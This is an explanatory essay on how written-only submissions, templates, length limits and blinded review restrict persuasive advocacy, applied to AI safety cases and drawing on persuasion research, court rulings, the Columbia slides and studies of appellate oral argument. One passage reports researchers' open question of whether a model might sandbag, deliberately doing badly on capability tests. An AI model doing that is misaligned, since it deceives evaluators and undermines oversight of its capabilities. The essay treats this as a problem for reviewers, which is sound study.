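# Written submissions, fixed formats and blinded review as limits on persuasive advocacy

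## What it means to restrict an advocate's channel

A channel restriction is a rule that limits the medium, form, length or visible source of what an advocate presents to a reviewer. The advocate is whoever argues for a conclusion, which can be a lawyer, an author, a company that builds AI, or an AI system itself. The reviewer is whoever judges the case, such as a judge, a journal's referee, a regulator or an outside assessor. Courts limit how long a lawyer may speak, journals remove authors' names from manuscripts, and safety regulators prescribe the headings a company must use in its argument. People who write such rules usually hope that the reviewer will attend more to the claims and evidence and less to the advocate's skill in presenting them.

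AI developers are now in the advocate's position, because they publish risk reports arguing how much risk their models pose. In its risk report of February 2026, the AI company Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section with access to some unpublished material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and wrote an updated review to cover the changes it anticipated.

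Suppose a developer must defend a new model to reviewers. Under one set of rules, the reviewers read only the written report. Under another, they can also phone the staff who wrote it and press them on the weak points. Under a third, they get the report with the company's name removed, so they don't know whether it came from a firm they admire. The facts about the model would be the same in each case, but the reviewers might reach different judgments.

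### The safety case

The document in such a review is often a safety case or something close to it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a safety case into four components and illustrates each with a sketch for an imaginary model. The objective defines "safe enough". In the sketch, the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million a year. The argument explains why the system meets the objective, here because the model lacks the ability to do serious harm even if it tried. Evidence, such as test results and reports from outside experts who attacked the system, supports the claims in the argument. The scope states the conditions under which the case is valid, for instance that the public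 can reach the model only through an online interface, and that the developer must write a new case once the model has improved past a set margin.

Buhl and colleagues stress that a safety case needs more than relevant data or a checklist of good practices. The developer has to explain why the evidence is enough, and the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. A decision-maker, such as a company's board, then acts on the reviewed case, though sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes a version in which a red team looks for flaws and may reject the case and send it back to the writer with comments. The researchers also conceded that nobody yet knew how to write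 a full and correct safety case for a frontier system (one of the most capable general-purpose models).

According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and builders of high-rise blocks have since adopted them. They quote an established definition that requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". A case can compel a reader without being valid, which is the main reason to restrict an advocate's channel. Safety engineers call the bureaucratic form of this failure "paper safety", an exercise in confirming what the company already believed. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation had a related concern when it rewrote its guidance in June 2026. Its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes the change as a return to documents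 that operators use to run a plant safely, and a move away from documents they produce mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

### Medium, form, quantity and source

In 1948 the political scientist Harold Lasswell summarized the study of communication in one question: "Who says what in what channel to whom with what effect?" (quoted in Kruglanski and Thompson, *Persuasion by a Single Route*, 1999). The question is a fair guide to the devices that courts, journals and regulators use, because each one limits some part of the communication that the question describes.

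Blinding limits what the reviewer learns about the advocate, the *who* in Lasswell's terms. In double-blind review, the journal tells neither the author nor the reviewer who the other is. In single-blind review, the journal hides only the reviewer's identity, so the rule does not restrict the advocate. Limits on medium restrict Lasswell's *channel* in its narrow sense, writing or speech. For example, a court imposes such a limit when it decides an appeal on the written briefs without a hearing.

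Limits on form and quantity constrain what an advocate can present but leave the substance to the advocate. A template limits form by giving every advocate a fixed list of headings, questions or claims to fill in. Diagram notations such as Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence go further and require the writer to draw the links between a safety claim and its support. Limits on quantity cap the number of pages, words or minutes.

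One rule often limits several of these at once. A court that replaces a half-hour hearing with a ten-page brief changes both the medium and the quantity, and anyone who studied the effect on its decisions would have trouble telling which change caused it. Speech also conveys an advocate's voice, accent and manner, and it lets the reviewer interrupt with questions. A rule that allows only writing removes all of this, even though the chance to interrupt is not a distraction.

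### Cues and content

The case for all these devices rests on a distinction between content and cues. Content is the claims, evidence and reasoning in a submission. A cue is a feature that sways judgment but has no bearing on whether the claims are true, such as a confident voice or an attractive layout.

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1981, is a well-known psychological account of when cues work. "Elaboration" means thinking about the substance of a message. Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, describe the model's two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people weigh the arguments and form an opinion from the favourable or unfavourable thoughts they have as they do so. On the peripheral route, they think little and rely on an association or a rule of thumb, such as that experts are usually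 right. Motivation and ability determine which route predominates. People mostly take the central route when they have a stake in the question and time to study it, and the peripheral route when they are bored, distracted or unable to follow the subject. The routes are the ends of a continuum, and between them both can operate.

A reader who is thinking little may just count the arguments in a message, so an advocate gains by adding weak ones, but a reader who is thinking hard judges each argument on its quality, and the weak ones then hurt the case. The model also predicts that opinions formed by careful thought will last longer and better withstand later counter-arguments. This is good when the reviewer is right, but it also implies that a reviewer persuaded by a bad argument after long study will be hard to win back.

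### The motivated expert

Trained assessors may need channel restrictions too, not only juries and the general public. A specialist who reviews safety cases for a living has both the motivation and the ability to think hard about an argument, so the model's basic prediction is that simple cues should have little effect and the quality of the argument a large one. But in Petty and Briñol's fuller account, the same feature can influence people in several ways, some of which depend on the reader thinking hard.

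When the evidence is ambiguous, even a careful reader tends to think more favourably about a message if they believe its source is an expert. Evidence about what a new AI model might do in the world is often ambiguous, so in safety review a reader's own expertise may protect less against this effect than one would expect. Readers also think more favourably about messages that agree with their existing views, and no restriction on the advocate can remove that bias.

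Source information can also affect how much readers trust their own thoughts about a message. People rely more on thoughts they trust, and they trust their thoughts more when they learn that the message came from a credible source. This can hurt the advocate, because a reader who found a report weak should become surer of that after discovering that a respected body wrote it. According to Petty and Briñol, this effect on confidence occurs when people learn the source after reading, whereas knowing the source beforehand biases the thoughts themselves. In a blinded review, it should therefore matter when the reviewer learns the developer's name, as well as whether the reviewer ever does.

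Blinding could even weaken scrutiny. When people are unsure how much effort a message deserves, they read it more closely if they doubt the source's honesty. If safety reviewers do the same, removing a distrusted company's name from its report would remove a reason to check the figures.

Experts are not always able to take the central route, either. An expert who has three days to read four hundred pages, or who trained in a neighbouring field, may rely somewhat more on peripheral cues. A length limit could help such a reader focus on the content again, which is an argument for restriction separate from concerns about charm or prestige.

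Some psychologists reject the two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson hold that a source's expertise and an argument in the text are both evidence from which the reader draws a conclusion. "The author is an expert, and experts are usually right" is an inference, and so is "the model failed the test, and models that fail it cannot do the task". They accept that source and message are different things but deny that the difference matters to how persuasion works. Even if they are wrong about the psychology, their objection gives people who design reviews a reason to look for cues beyond the title page. A feature is evidence if it bears on the truth of the claim, and otherwise only a cue, wherever it appears and however hard the reader is thinking. A company's name is evidence if the company's past reports have proved accurate, but a cue if it merely impresses. A sentence in the argument is also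 a cue if it persuades only by its tone.

### Excluded evidence and pass marks

Courts also keep material from a reviewer by ruling evidence inadmissible, which can look like a channel restriction. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering an expert witness must show, among other things, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), an account by the drafting committee's reporter, explains that the amendment rejected a line of lower-court decisions in which judges had treated unreliability as a reason to give testimony less weight rather than exclude it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has since drafted a Rule 707, which would apply the same tests to AI output that a party offers without an expert. One of the committee's concerns was that nobody can cross-examine an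 AI process. In May 2026 it held the draft back for further study.

A lawyer whose brief exceeds a length limit can shorten it and make the same claim on the same evidence, but rewording can't restore the evidence lost when a judge excludes an expert. Draft Rule 707 combines a channel restriction with a limit on evidence. The party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system produced its output reliably, which is partly a requirement about how the evidence reaches the court.

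A manufacturer has little room for advocacy when a regulator decides by a fixed test and pass mark. Older safety regimes worked somewhat like this, with companies following set design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. Regulators of driverless vehicles have recently moved toward relying on manufacturers' arguments. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Minutes of the forum's March session, on the website GlobalAutoRegs, record that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety case, its safety management and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict test methods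 and pass/fail criteria.

AI poses a further obstacle to deciding by tests alone. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute list among their open questions whether a future model might "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of its capabilities. Somebody would have to argue that the model had not done so, and reviewers will keep hearing from advocates as long as test results need that much interpretation.

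### What a restriction can cost

A rule that removes a misleading cue may also remove information. American evidence law addresses this trade-off in Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The note to the rule, in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), explains unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", commonly an emotional one. This is close to the idea of a cue. North Carolina has a similar rule, and the UNC School of Government's *Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time [Rule 403]* says a judge should first consider a milder remedy, such as an instruction to the jury.

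A judge applying Rule 403 can examine the disputed evidence and weigh what it proves against the harm it might do. Someone who sets a page limit or a blinding rule cannot do this, because the rule will exclude information from submissions that nobody has written yet.

| What the rule limits | Cues it can remove | Information it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Medium (writing only) | Voice, manner, personal charm | Answers to follow-up questions; hesitation when a question hits a weak point |
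| Form (template or notation) | Storytelling, flattering order and emphasis | Hazards and arguments that fit no heading |
| Quantity (pages or minutes) | Bulk, repetition | Caveats, raw data, secondary evidence |
| Source (name removed) | Prestige, liking or dislike of the company | Track record, conflicts of interest |

Safety engineers still disagree about what is lost when the form of a submission is restricted. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments for AI into hard standards, because safety cases belong to a style of regulation that sets a goal and lets each company show how its own system meets it. A template makes submissions easier to compare but takes away some of that freedom.

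Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on how large the two effects are, which a simple numerical model can compare, and on which mistakes do more harm. The reviewer of a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, so information missing from a sound case tends to delay or block a system that deserved approval. In an unsound case, the missing information might have been the only sign of a problem, such as an engineer's hesitation on a call or the name of a company whose last report proved wrong.

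## Written evidence in place of speech

A reviewer who reads a submission cannot observe the advocate's manner or interrupt, as a listener could, but can follow the argument at their own pace. The reviewer can stop at a doubtful step, turn back to see whether a figure has changed, and compare the report with the test data. A colleague can later read the same text and check the reviewer's conclusion against it.

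A recording allows some of this, but less conveniently. In *Comparing Attitudes Toward Different Consent Mediums*, a small interview study, some people who wanted to review part of a video thought rewinding would waste time.

The medium also affects what the advocate produces. *How Communication Mediums Shape the Message* (2016) argues that the medium people use shapes their words, topics, structure and tone. A writer has time to reconsider, and can correct a careless claim or remove an awkward admission.

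### Easy and hard messages

In 1969 the psychologist William McGuire reviewed experiments that compared speech with writing. He noticed that people generally understood written messages better, but that most of the studies found speech more persuasive. McGuire suggested that persuasion depends on both taking in a message (reception) and accepting it (yielding). Writing would help reception, so speech would have to increase yielding by enough to outweigh that advantage.

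Chaiken (1975), in *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, found the older evidence that speech persuades more than writing weaker than reviewers had claimed, and ran a new experiment. Students at the University of Massachusetts thought they were evaluating a training programme for law students. They read about a company that had failed to pay its unionized workers a Christmas bonus, and were then given a law student's argument for the company, about 955 words long. Some read a transcript, some heard a recording and some watched a video. The recording and video each lasted about seven minutes, and the readers had seven minutes with the transcript.

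The argument had an easy and a hard version with essentially the same content. Sentences averaged about 20 words in the easy version and 30 in the hard one, which also used rarer words, such as "wage accretion" for "wage increase". Chaiken then asked the students whether the company should have to compensate its workers and compared their answers with those of 47 students who had seen only the background facts. The table shows how far the 252 students in the analysis moved toward the company's side, on average, on a 15-point scale.

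| Medium | Easy message | Hard message |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.94 | 4.73 |
| Audio | 3.75 | 2.32 |
| Video | 4.78 | 3.02 |

Video did best with the easy message, and writing with the hard one. The overall pattern was statistically strong, but most of the gaps between pairs of averages were not. Among students who received the same version, only the gap between writing and audio for the hard message passed Chaiken's strict test.

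Readers also recalled more of the law student's arguments, 2.37 on average against 1.98 for listeners and 1.92 for viewers, and the advantage came mostly from the hard message. Chaiken and Alice Eagly, who supervised the thesis, published an experiment in 1976. Judging from the summary in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, a textbook chapter by Stiff and Mongeau (2016), it had the same design and pattern of results. It is probably the published form of the thesis, so the two should not count as separate confirmations.

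Safety cases are hard messages, so this evidence suggests that writing should help reviewers understand them. The experiment could not show whether writing also helps reviewers tell a sound case from an unsound one, because Chaiken varied the difficulty of the message but not the quality of its reasoning. Readers did not list more counterarguments than listeners or viewers did. Writing made the advocate more persuasive when the message was hard, which is a benefit only if the advocate is right.

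Kasper and Morris, in *The Effect of Presentation Media on Recipient Performance in Text-based Information Systems*, also found that reading aids comprehension. The 24 business faculty and graduate students they tested understood messages better by reading than by listening, but thought them equally difficult either way, so listeners may not notice what they have missed. Recall varied with education in a 2009 study of news that Stiff and Mongeau cite. People with advanced degrees recalled more from written reports than from television, and the reverse was true of people with no more than a high-school education.

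### Confidence, likeability and trust

Chaiken's experiment also tested a confident voice, the standard example of a cue. An amateur actor delivered each spoken version twice, once with a confident tone and posture and once with a doubtful tone and posture. The students noticed the difference and rated the confident speaker as more expert. But their opinions moved by an average of 3.78 points in the confident conditions and 3.40 in the others, a small difference that chance could easily explain.

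Likeability had a clearer effect. According to Stiff and Mongeau, Chaiken and Eagly found in 1983 that a likeable speaker persuaded people more on video than in audio or writing, and that the reverse was true of an unlikeable speaker. In two studies from the 1970s, live and video messages similarly helped speakers who seemed trustworthy and hurt those who did not. This happens because seeing a speaker draws attention to the speaker's traits. A rule requiring written submissions should therefore remove an advantage that charming advocates have over awkward ones.

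*Is bad news on TV tickers good news?* recounts Druckman's research on the televised debate between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon. Druckman found that people who watched the debate relied more on the candidates' personal traits than people who heard it on the radio.

A much larger comparison of video with text found a modest difference. MIT News' *Is watching believing?* describes two survey experiments that Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues ran in 2021 with 7,609 Americans. The first used 48 political advertisements and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each item, participants watched the video, read a transcript or received nothing. Those who watched were somewhat more likely than those who read the transcript to believe the events had really happened. Video's advantage over text in changing attitudes and behaviour was only a third as large.

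The researchers called this persuasive advantage minimal, but it was about as large as the gap between reading the transcript and receiving nothing. That would mean video moved people roughly twice as far as text did, though neither moved them much. A reviewer who switches from video to text might therefore avoid a good part of this small effect. The participants were also members of the public judging short clips, whereas safety reviewers spend days on a technical case and may talk with its authors repeatedly.

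### Judging truthfulness from demeanour

A speaker's manner would be worth keeping if it helped the reviewer judge whether the speaker was honest. People can read a speaker's confidence. Chaiken describes an earlier experiment in which an actor on video mouthed a message to the same soundtrack with confident, neutral or doubtful body language. Judges estimated the actor's confidence accurately, and viewers agreed with the message more when the actor looked more confident.

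People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truth. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 research reports, in which 24,483 people judged whether statements were true without training or special aids. Participants were right 54% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They identified 47% of the lies and accepted 61% of the true statements.

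A reviewer with this level of skill who hears 100 lies and 100 true statements will suspect 47 of the lies and 39 of the true statements, so only about 55% of the suspicions will be correct. Bond and DePaulo also found that people judged lies more accurately when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see the speaker, which suggests that the face is a poor guide to whether someone is lying.

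A hesitation can still be useful if it leads a reviewer to ask a question. An engineer who pauses before answering may be lying or being careful, and the reviewer can't tell which from the pause alone. A reviewer who then asks for the test logs will get evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's manner. Demeanour also doesn't help reviewers catch honest mistakes, because a developer's employee who sincerely believes a false claim about a model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

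### Two rulings on written hearings

American courts have had to decide when a person has a right to speak in person. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged the procedure for ending their welfare payments. If a caseworker and a supervisor concluded that someone no longer qualified, the city sent a letter with its reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record, and could include a written statement. The recipient could not appear before that official, and could speak and question witnesses only at a later hearing, after the payments had stopped.

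In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution required giving welfare recipients a chance to speak before their payments ended. The Court reasoned that most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and could not get professional help. Writing also prevented them from fitting their arguments to the points the official seemed to think important. Where someone's honesty was in doubt, the Court called written submissions "a wholly unsatisfactory basis for decision". It also considered it unsafe to rely on the caseworker to speak for the recipient, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against them. In a footnote, the Court left open whether writing might be enough when nobody disputed the facts, as often happens in appeals.

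Judges soon disagreed about whether written participation could be enough. In a disability benefits case that later reached the U.S. Supreme Court, one lower-court judge dissented from the suggestion that it might be.

The Court accepted a mainly written procedure in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge, who received disability benefits, had completed a questionnaire about his health, and the state agency had obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant. According to the Social Security Administration, the agency then wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded his disability had ended, gave its reasons and offered him time to send more information. He replied in writing, disputing one description of his condition. After losing his benefits, he relied on *Goldberg* to argue that he should have had a hearing first.

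In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a disability benefits recipient and explained why the objections to written submissions in *Goldberg* did not apply. The questionnaire showed recipients what information mattered. Much of the important evidence came from doctors, who could write effectively and attach X-rays and laboratory results. Before benefits stopped, the agency summarized its evidence, let the recipient's representative read the file and invited a reply, so recipients could address the agency's specific concerns. The Court acknowledged that honesty might matter in some disability cases, but it held that procedures should suit typical cases, not rare exceptions.

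The stakes also differed, because welfare recipients could lose their only means of living while they waited, whereas eligibility for disability benefits did not depend on financial need. Both rulings concerned payments that stopped before a full hearing, and disability recipients could still have a hearing afterwards. *Mathews* therefore gives limited support to a system in which the written case is the reviewer's only evidence.

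The parties also argued about how often the written procedure produced wrong decisions. The reversal rate ranged from 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions to 3.3% overall, depending on the method of counting. The Court gave these figures little weight. They also don't isolate the effect of speech, because people choose whether to appeal and may bring new evidence when they do.

The demeanour research weakens one of the arguments in *Goldberg*, because watching a witness is a poor way to detect lies. It does not affect the argument about flexibility, because a spoken answer can expose a contradiction or lead to a document that nobody had mentioned, whether or not the listener can read the speaker's face. The procedure in *Mathews* achieved some of this flexibility in writing by letting the recipient reply.

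An AI developer can write well and can afford professional help, so the first objection in *Goldberg* hardly applies to it. But the Court in *Mathews* also relied on "routine, standard, and unbiased medical reports" from specialists who had examined the worker. A developer that tests its own model and writes its own safety case has a stake in the result. The comparison with *Mathews* is stronger when an independent party has run the tests.

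### The Columbia slides

A rule that only requires writing would let an advocate submit slides. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows why that may not be enough. Foam insulation struck the shuttle during its launch in January 2003. While the crew was in orbit, engineers tried to estimate the damage and presented their analysis on PowerPoint slides. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing everyone on board.

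The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reproduced one of these slides with criticisms by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. According to the slide's title, a review of test data indicated "conservatism", which a manager could easily take to mean that the real damage would be less than predicted. Tufte wrote that the word referred only to the choice of models used for the prediction. The slide's last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test object as 3 cubic inches. The foam was thus 640 times as large as the objects used to calibrate the model, although later analysis reduced the figure to about 400.

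The slide's warning that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database" sat near the bottom of six levels of headings and bullet points, which organized just 11 simple sentences. The words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill the crew. Tufte suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

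The information was on the page, but the layout made it look minor and no sentence explained what followed from it. A technical paper would at least have had room to explain why a model calibrated on small objects could apply to a much larger one. The Board noted that information is inevitably lost when engineers condense an analysis to fit a slide or a standard form. During its own investigation, NASA officials often gave it slides instead of technical reports, a practice it called "endemic".

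Time limits made the problem worse. Staff shortened the briefing to 40 minutes, then cut it to a three-minute item for the team managing the mission. The Board also found faults that no document would have fixed. Managers had refused the engineers' request for images of the shuttle, and the leader of the management meetings had rushed to conclude that there was no safety problem. Better writing might have made the danger harder to miss, but no one can know whether managers would have acted on it.

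### Cues that remain on the page

Writing removes voice, appearance and timing, but not fluency or an impressive vocabulary. Chaiken's readers moved further toward the company's side after the hard message than after the easy one, though both made the same argument. The gap did not pass the strict test, so it is only weak evidence that scholarly language can itself persuade a reader.

Wording can also make a writer seem strong or weak. *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality* compared powerful with powerless language in print, audio and video. The medium changed how much the style affected people's attitudes toward the recommendation, but not how the style affected their opinion of the speaker. An AI system can supply polished wording for any advocate or use it to argue its own case.

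Length is another cue that remains in writing, where it is easy to add. *More than scientists*, a study of climate videos, found that longer messages motivated viewers more, but the effect was slight. Length and a few measures of wording together explained only 3% of the variation in each viewer's motivation, while traits of the messenger, such as age and attractiveness, explained more than 21%. These figures may not apply to written reports, whose readers can't see the messenger.

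The writer also controls emphasis, as the Columbia slide shows, but a careful reader can correct for this by reading the last line as closely as the title. Selection is harder to correct for, because a reader can check every number in a developer's report and still not know which tests the developer ran and left out. Eldridge's representative could read the file behind the agency's summary. For the same protection, a safety reviewer needs access to the test records as well as the report.

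## Limits on oral argument in appeal courts

Appeals are often the kind of case that could still be decided on paper after *Goldberg*. A trial court or agency has already gathered the evidence, and the appeal judges mostly decide whether it applied the law correctly. American appeal courts now decide most cases on written briefs alone. In the rest, each side usually gets ten to thirty minutes to argue.

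### How the federal rules work

Most federal appeals go to one of the regional courts of appeals, known as circuits, where three judges sit together. Each side first files a written argument, called a brief. Rule 32 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure allows 13,000 words for a main brief and 6,500 for a reply, and a lawyer who wants more must ask the court's permission.

The judges then read the briefs and the record of the earlier proceedings, and decide whether to hear the lawyers. Under Rule 34, they must allow oral argument unless all three agree that it is unnecessary, for one of three reasons:

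- the appeal is frivolous;
- an earlier decision has already settled the question on which the case turns;
- the briefs and record present the facts and arguments adequately, and hearing the lawyers would not significantly help the judges decide.

The last ground leaves a lot to the judges' discretion, and circuits use it very differently. Venter (2017) reports in *The Case Against Oral Argument* that the Eleventh Circuit decided 92.3% of its cases on the briefs in 2016, while the Seventh Circuit allowed argument whenever both sides had a lawyer. The Seventh gave each side ten minutes in short cases and generally twenty or more in long ones. On short-argument days, its judges might hear nine cases in a row.

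The federal courts of appeals decided a little over 31,000 appeals on their merits in 2007 and heard oral argument in about 8,700 (28%), according to Kravitz's *Written and Oral Persuasion in the United States Courts* (2009). Many of the rest came from people without lawyers, whose appeals are argued less often. *Wither Oral Argument?* (Martin and Freeman, 2018) leaves out such cases and still reports that only two circuits heard argument in more than half of their appeals.

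### From speeches to questions

The United States inherited a legal system that relied on speech. Until fairly recently, English judges learned everything they knew about a case from what lawyers told them in court. The early US Supreme Court also relied on oral argument. In 1841, lawyers spent eight days arguing the *Amistad* case, about Africans who had seized a slave ship.

Kravitz traces how the Court cut these speeches back. It first required a printed brief in 1821, and from 1833 it let lawyers submit a case entirely on paper, which spared them a long journey. In 1849 it limited each lawyer to two hours. The same rule barred lawyers from speaking unless they had filed a printed outline, and from citing any book or case not mentioned in it. By 1871 the limit was two hours a side, and it is now half an hour a side. Kravitz suggests causes including a growing caseload, the distances lawyers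 had to travel and a shortage of lawyers trained in the English oral tradition.

The courts of appeals began deciding some cases without argument around the mid-twentieth century. In the late 1960s the Fifth Circuit, which then covered much of the South, set up panels of judges who screened appeals and sent the simpler ones to a "summary calendar" with no hearing. Other circuits adopted similar programmes in the 1970s, and a 1979 amendment to Rule 34 set minimum national standards for them.

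Judges have also taken over much of the time that remains. Corley and Feldman (2023) write in *Does Quality Matter?* that Supreme Court justices now ask so many questions that lawyers often can't get through the points they prepared. A lawyer who speaks without interruption can choose the order and emphasis and pass quickly over the weakest part of the case, but a judge who asks questions chooses the subject, and the court can see when the lawyer avoids it. Wolfson, an Illinois appeal judge, writes in *Oral Argument* that when a lawyer replies "I'll get to that", the judges assume there is no good answer.

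At the European Court of Human Rights, lawyers make their submissions without interruption. The judges usually hold their questions until the end, and the lawyers may take some time to think before replying.

A time limit therefore mostly restricts what the court can find out if the judges fill ten minutes with questions, whereas in 1849, when lawyers gave speeches, it restricted the advocate.

### Justice Blackmun's grades

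The best-known evidence that oral argument affects decisions comes from the private notes of Harry Blackmun, who sat on the Supreme Court from 1970 to 1994. Blackmun graded the lawyers as they argued. In one case he gave a lawyer 5 out of 8 and wrote, "The argument has persuaded me to reverse."

Johnson, Spriggs and Wahlbeck (2007), in *Oral Advocacy Before the United States Supreme Court*, collected the grades Justice Blackmun gave lawyers in a random sample of 539 cases. Blackmun graded first in letters, then from 1 to 100, then from 1 to 8, so they converted each grade into its distance from the average on its scale. For each case, they subtracted the grade of the lawyer defending the lower court's decision from the grade of the lawyer appealing against it, and tested whether the difference predicted 3,421 votes by the other justices. They left out Blackmun's votes because he might have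 given better grades to the side he already favoured.

Their statistical model also accounted for each justice's ideological distance from the side appealing, the case's complexity and whether the case reached the front page of the *New York Times*. It included the lawyers' experience and background too, such as whether they worked for the federal government or had clerked at the Court.

With every factor at its average or most common value, a justice had a 59.2% chance of voting for the appealing side. If that side's lawyer did better than usual by one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference), the chance rose to 65.0%. At the widest gaps between lawyers in the sample, it was 81.4% when the appealing side had the better lawyer and 32.9% when the other side did, but few cases are close to that uneven.

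Ideology mattered more than the quality of argument. The chance of a favourable vote was 39.6% from a justice one standard deviation less sympathetic than average and 76.3% from a justice one standard deviation more sympathetic. Improving the argument from one standard deviation below average to one above would raise the chance from about 53% to 65%, roughly a third as much. But even with a justice unsympathetic to the side appealing, the better performance raised the chance from 35.6% to 43.8%.

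Johnson and colleagues expected oral argument to matter most in complex cases, where justices should need more help, but found no such effect. This casts doubt on the assumption that questioning helps most with difficult material. However, they measured complexity by counting the legal issues and provisions in a case, which is weak evidence of its technical difficulty.

### The missing briefs

A lawyer who argues well has probably also filed a good brief, so Blackmun's grades for oral argument would still predict the justices' votes if the justices were responding to the briefs. Johnson and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out that explanation.

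Corley and Feldman found the briefs for 489 of the cases in the same sample. They scored the writing with BriefCatch, an editing program that rates legal prose on qualities such as concision and flow. As a rough measure of legal substance, they counted the Supreme Court precedents each brief cited. Oral argument still predicted the votes after they controlled for both measures.

| Quality of the appealing side's argument, relative to its opponent's | Johnson and colleagues | Corley and Feldman |
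|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | about 53% | 48.4% |
| Average | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| One standard deviation above average | 65.0% | 74.0% |

The percentages are chances of a vote for the side appealing, and the 53% figure is calculated from the published results. The effect looks larger in the second study, but Corley and Feldman used a model that gives every case its own starting point, which tends to produce bigger estimates. The difference therefore doesn't mean that adding the briefs made argument more important.

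Writing quality made no detectable difference to the votes, but sides that cited more precedents than their opponents won more often. Corley and Feldman conclude that the justices respond more to substance than to style. That may be right, but a count of citations can't show whether a brief applied the precedents well. Two briefs can match in writing quality and number of citations but differ greatly in the strength of their reasoning, and the grades for oral argument may still reflect that difference.

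The strength of the case could also affect a lawyer's grade, because a lawyer with the law on their side will find it easier to sound convincing. Johnson and colleagues tried to check for this. They reasoned that an appellant probably had a strong case if the justices had agreed unanimously to hear the appeal. Lawyers for those appellants did not get higher grades, which is mildly reassuring, although the justices can agree to hear a case for many other reasons.

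Johnson and colleagues classified every sentence of Blackmun's notes in 70 of the cases and found that 95% concerned the substance of the argument. This suggests that he was grading the content, but people do not always write down what impressed them. He also noted where some of the lawyers had gone to law school, and graduates of elite schools scored 1.3 points higher on a 100-point scale after allowing for their experience. They may have argued better, or knowing their background may have influenced his grades.

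Every case in both studies had an oral argument, so the studies show that the side with the better performance tended to win, but not what the Court would have decided without argument. Blackmun's single grade cannot distinguish between two readings of this result. Supporters of oral argument can take it as evidence that lawyers tell the justices useful things. People who want to restrict oral argument can point out that the most experienced lawyers scored about 7 points higher than the least experienced, and conclude that argument rewards the side that can hire them.

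### How often judges change their minds

According to the American Academy of Appellate Lawyers' *Oral Argument Task Force Report* (2015), federal appeal judges say that oral argument changes their view of the outcome in about 10 to 20% of the cases they hear. They say it more often influences their reasoning or their view of lesser issues.

Most figures for how often oral argument changes a judge's view are estimates from memory, but Myron Bright and Richard Arnold of the Eighth Circuit kept records of their views before and after argument. In cases decided between September 1982 and June 1983, Bright's view changed 31% of the time and Arnold's 17%.

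Other judges put the figure lower. Wolfson surveyed 16 of the 24 judges on the appeal court for the Chicago area. He first asked in what share of argued cases the hearing had affected their decision in any way, and the answers ran from none to all. He then asked in what share of those cases it had changed their mind about an issue. Nobody said more than 20%, and ten of the 16 said 5% or less. A judge who is affected by half of all arguments, and changes their mind in 5% of those cases, does so in one argued case in forty. Wolfson himself estimated that argument changes or makes up judges' minds in 5 to 10% of argued cases.

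Some judges say that oral argument mostly hurts the side that looked stronger on paper. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a Supreme Court justice, had seen few lawyers rescue a hopeless case at argument, but several lose all or part of a case they had been likely to win. Ruggero Aldisert, a federal appeal judge, found that when he changed his mind it was usually because the lawyer had not lived up to the brief: "the case was not won at oral argument; it was lost." If their experience is typical, a poor performance at a hearing is more likely to change the result than a charming one.

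These figures do not show that judges reached better conclusions after oral argument than before it. Appeals have no independently known correct answer to check against, and a judge who changes sides after a hearing may have been persuaded by a good point, a good performance or a colleague's question.

### Why argued and unargued appeals are hard to compare

Judges choose which appeals get oral argument, so comparing those appeals with the ones decided on paper would mislead. Wolfson explains that his court decided the easy and clear cases without argument, and scheduled hearings for those with troublesome or new legal questions or high stakes.

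Suppose a court receives 1,000 appeals, of which 700 are easy and 300 are hard. With or without oral argument, it would overturn the lower court's decision in 5% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones. If it hears argument only in the hard cases, appellants who argue will win six times as often as those who don't, even though argument had no effect on the outcomes.

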